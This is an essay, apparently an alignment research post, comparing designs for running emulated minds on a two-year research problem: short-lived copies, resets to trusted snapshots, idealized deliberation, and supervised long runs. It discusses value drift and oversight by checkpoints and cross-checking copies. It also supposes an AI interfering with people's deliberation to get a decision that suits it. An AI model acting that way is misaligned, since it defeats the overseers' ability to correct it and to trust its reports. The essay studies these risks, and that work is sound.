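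There is a little experimental evidence on dividing work this finely. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, had people spend ten minutes each on a programming problem and then pass their code to someone who had not seen it. The relays solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Copies of one person might understand each other's notes better than strangers do, but the programmers in a relay already know how to program. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* discusses whether someone could solve a textbook problem in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the subject and have 15 minutes each with the book. The statistician's copies would be in that position with algebraic geometry.

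Longer notes would not solve this. Suppose each copy works an eight-hour day and adds one page to the project's notes, which takes a minute to read. After about two working years, the 480th copy would spend almost its whole day reading. Summaries would help, but the copy writing a summary would decide what to keep, and each copy starts with the statistician's first-day belief that more data solves most problems.

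Notes passed between copies can also cause the drift that short lives are meant to prevent. Suppose each copy answers one letter from the salesman who wants her to ask for less evidence, then records how many test cases it now thinks are enough. If each new copy starts from the last recorded number, that number will fall from 1,000 to 133 over a hundred copies, as it would in one long-lived emulation. In the worst case, a note could lead every copy that reads it to pass on the same note.

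### Copies that return to a trusted state

A laboratory could save a brain emulation's state at any moment. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an employer would save a worker at her most productive, copy her whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards to free the computer for the next copy. He estimated that this might increase output several times over for tasks that take under an hour.

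Saved states could also give the employer workers with known motives. Testers could put copies of one state through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly. The employer could then make any number of copies with the same motives. Their values would ordinarily begin to change as they had different experiences, so each copy would agree to deletion after a limited time.

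This requires emulations that are willing to be deleted. Shulman thought that some people would be, because many who have considered the question agree with Parfit that psychological connections matter more than identity. They might see the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking. The comparison becomes less convincing the longer a copy runs, because deleting an emulation after two years of geometry would destroy two years of work, friendships and changes of mind.

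Resetting is a poor fit for the statistician's problem. If the laboratory returned her emulation to its first day every month, the emulation would live through the first month 24 times. Each time it might run the simulations and begin to doubt them, but it would never get far enough to work out small cases by hand.

For jobs that require learning, Shulman suggested taking a new snapshot after the worker had learned what she needed, and making the short-lived copies from that. The statistician's emulation would then have to learn the geometry only once, and thousands of copies could each spend a day looking for a counterexample. But the testers examined her before she learned the geometry. The new snapshot would have two more years of experience, and the laboratory would have to decide again whether to trust it.

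Suppose an emulation has a 1 per cent chance each month of going wrong in some lasting way. A copy that works for one day from the tested state has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of going wrong. For an emulation that studies for two years, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent. If it did go wrong, every copy made from it afterwards would have the same fault. The risk is concentrated in the run that does the learning, and a laboratory can watch one run far more closely than thousands.

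Shulman also suggested teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the ones that performed best, and deleting the rest. This might find the best way to teach the statistician geometry, but it would also favour any other change that raised test scores, including a change in her values.

Whoever chooses the trusted state has a lot of power. Shulman described how copies of a single state could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and could either uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. An essay on the blog Cold Takes describes a hypothetical virtual community whose software restores everyone to an earlier state if a new leader takes power or a different religion becomes dominant. The laboratory could similarly reset the emulation whenever it reached an unwelcome conclusion. If two runs in eight produce a number instead of advice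 to restate the question, a manager who wants a number will get one after four attempts on average.

### Long deliberation in good conditions

Christiano's earlier work took the opposite approach and gave a person as much time to think as she needed. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal for a powerful AI without having to list what people value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" for approaches that specify a way of finding out what is good and leave the answer to that process. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version, in which the value of a possible world *w* is

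*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

In Christiano's version, a person in a hypothetical simulation reflects with the help of a very powerful computer, then gives a verdict. The AI could reason about what the verdict would probably be and act on its best estimate, without needing to run the simulation.

The design relies on the person's surroundings to keep her judgement sound. Her simulated environment is fairly benign, she has no deadline, and the AI cannot send her messages that might influence the verdict. In a later discussion about people deliberating in a sealed place, Christiano imagined them gradually improving their lives there until the place resembled a small city and then a small country. He called the 2012 proposal "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing the goal would not obviously cause a disaster, but he did not consider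 it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

Dai was less confident about the surroundings. He pointed out that people have no record of making philosophical progress in such conditions, and that human opinions tend to diverge when no experiment or proof can check them. The statistician's problem would be more ordinary. Ten years of studying textbooks would keep her from meeting the salesman, but also from meeting the geometer. She also couldn't ask anyone at the laboratory which settings of the model they consider plausible, and her final answer depended on their judgment.

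Christiano later changed his mind about using hypothetical people. In the newer proposal, the AI keeps real people safe, lets them deliberate however they like, preserves their options, and does what they eventually decide. He expected this to be safer and easier to build. But the AI would be in the same world as the people it serves, so it could interfere with their deliberation to get a decision that suited it.

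To discourage this, he suggested that people regularly judge the changes they have been through. Every hour or so, they would estimate how much of what they value was lost when they became who they are now, from 0 to 100 per cent. The AI's score would be the final verdict *v* multiplied by what was left after each loss *l*:

score = *v* × (1 − *l*₁) × (1 − *l*₂) × … × (1 − *l*ₙ)

If each hour reduced the score by one part in 100,000, about 84 per cent of it would remain after two years. But if the AI replaced the people with obedient substitutes, the factor for that hour would be close to zero, and no verdict from the substitutes could make up for it. If the formula averaged the hourly factors instead of multiplying them, one terrible hour would barely change the score. Christiano expected problems with the exact formula but thought the general direction was promising.

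Multiplying also helps against slow manipulation. If the statistician recognised each exchange with the salesman as a 2 per cent loss, a hundred exchanges would leave only 13 per cent of the score. But if she noticed nothing, the score would not fall. The method therefore needs judges who understand an influence at least as well as the AI does, and Christiano regards achieving that as the main part of the safety problem.

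A laboratory that followed this approach would gain no time, because it would wait while the real statistician studied for two years, using AI to protect her work and keep its options open. Christiano expects that people with long enough to reflect would eventually become emulations, partly for the speed, and then they would need some way to notice their own drift.

### Long runs under supervision

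Wyeth argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that a one-time copy tends to drift, so it would have to keep studying its original just to maintain an accurate picture of what she wants. Otherwise, he suspects, an emulation that at first served her almost perfectly would come to care about her only somewhat, or perhaps less.

Renewed study is complicated because the original changes too. While the emulation studies geometry, the statistician spends the months on other projects. Retraining the emulation to match her would remove its new respect for abstraction along with any faults. The laboratory would have to match it to her on central commitments, such as not claiming more than the data support, and leave it free to differ on what it has studied and she has not, but nobody has a reliable way to separate those commitments from the effects of study.

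The original could also review the emulation at checkpoints, but this limits how much speed is useful. If the laboratory pauses the emulation after each month of its work while the statistician spends a day reviewing it, the emulation can do at most a month of work per calendar day, however fast it runs.

| Speed | Time to run two years of work | Total time with 24 days of review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 146 days | 170 days |
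| 100 times human | 7 days | 31 days |
| 10,000 times human | Under 2 hours | 24 days |

Increasing an emulation's speed from 5 to 100 times human speed saves more than four months, but increasing it further to 10,000 times saves only another week. Wyeth hopes that emulations could do alignment research about 100 times faster than people, and he warns that running at 10,000 times human speed could drive a copy insane. At that speed, an emulation would experience a one-day wait for the geometer's reply as 27 years.

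By the eighteenth month, the statistician could no longer follow the emulation's mathematics. She could check that it still cared about the laboratory's question and had more than one correspondent, but she couldn't tell whether its impatience with simulations was good judgement or drift. Earlier versions of the emulation might be better reviewers than she was. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people could preserve emulated minds and ask them about future choices. The laboratory could restart the copy it saved in month 12 and ask it to assess the month-18 version. The month-12 copy would know enough geometry to follow the argument.

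It would also be more likely to notice slow changes. If the salesman's hundred exchanges were spread evenly over the two years, the number of test cases the emulation wanted would fall by about 8 per cent between months 17 and 18, by 40 per cent between months 12 and 18, and by 78 per cent between the first day and month 18. A copy from month 17 might well miss the change, but one from month 12 would be much less likely to.

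Several copies could also work at the same time and check each other. Christiano calls one version of this reliability amplification. He imagines that one day in a million he might have an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed, and a large group of his copies would be very unlikely to share it on the same day. If each of three copies has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two make one is about 2.8 per cent.

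Copies often make the same mistakes. Christiano notes that an argument that turns one copy against the project will probably turn all of them. In the materials study described earlier, 15 of 16 runs of one AI model chose the same faulty database entry. The laboratory could reduce this problem by giving the copies different books and correspondents. If only one copy wrote to the salesman, and only that copy started asking for less evidence, the cause would be easy to find. The laboratory could also emulate other people. Wyeth would eventually emulate more than ten people, so that the rest could band together against any who turned out to be dangerous.

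Supervision can also prevent good changes. If the statistician could order a reset whenever she disagreed with the emulation, she might erase the restated question. It would be safer to let her pause the run and ask for an explanation first.

### How much learning the problem needs

The table applies the four designs to the statistician's two-year problem.

| Design | What the emulation would learn | What the laboratory would probably get | Main risks |
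|---|---|---|---|
| One-day copies with notes | Facts that fit in notes, but little geometry | Simulations, literature searches and routine checks | Nobody has the idea that takes months of study; notes carry drift |
| Resets to a trusted state | Nothing lasting, unless the laboratory takes a new snapshot | Many attempts at whatever she could already do | The laboratory discards the learning, or copies a fault from an untested snapshot |
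| Long deliberation in good conditions | As much as time and the available books allow | A considered view of what to aim for, but slowly if the people are real | Nobody outside corrects mistakes; an AI in the same world could interfere |
| Long runs under supervision | Geometry, and new habits of thought | A counterexample and a restated question, in about six months at five times human speed | Reviewers miss slow drift or reverse good changes |

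A laboratory that only wants more simulations, or a check of somebody's code, should use one-day copies or resets. The statistician can already do this work on her first day, so letting the emulation change would add risk for no benefit.

If the problem requires a subject already covered in books, the laboratory can combine two designs. It could supervise one or more emulations while they learn the geometry, examine the result carefully, and then make short-lived copies to search for counterexamples. An emulation built on a language model may already know the textbooks, which would shorten the learning or make it unnecessary.

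Long runs are most valuable when the problem needs concepts that nobody has yet. Each new idea then depends on earlier ones and may change what the researcher thinks is worth trying next, so there is no point at which she has finished learning and could be saved as a snapshot. One-day copies are weakest here, because they would often have to pass on a way of seeing the problem that the first person to have it cannot yet explain. Real people deliberating at their own pace may still be better when the question is what to value and no one has to decide early.

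The laboratory may not know in advance which kind of problem it has. On her first day, the statistician expected larger simulations to answer the question. The laboratory could begin with short-lived copies and look at how they fail. If twenty copies report that the error has stopped shrinking, and all propose a larger simulation, more copies are unlikely to help, and the laboratory has a good reason to give one of them time to study.
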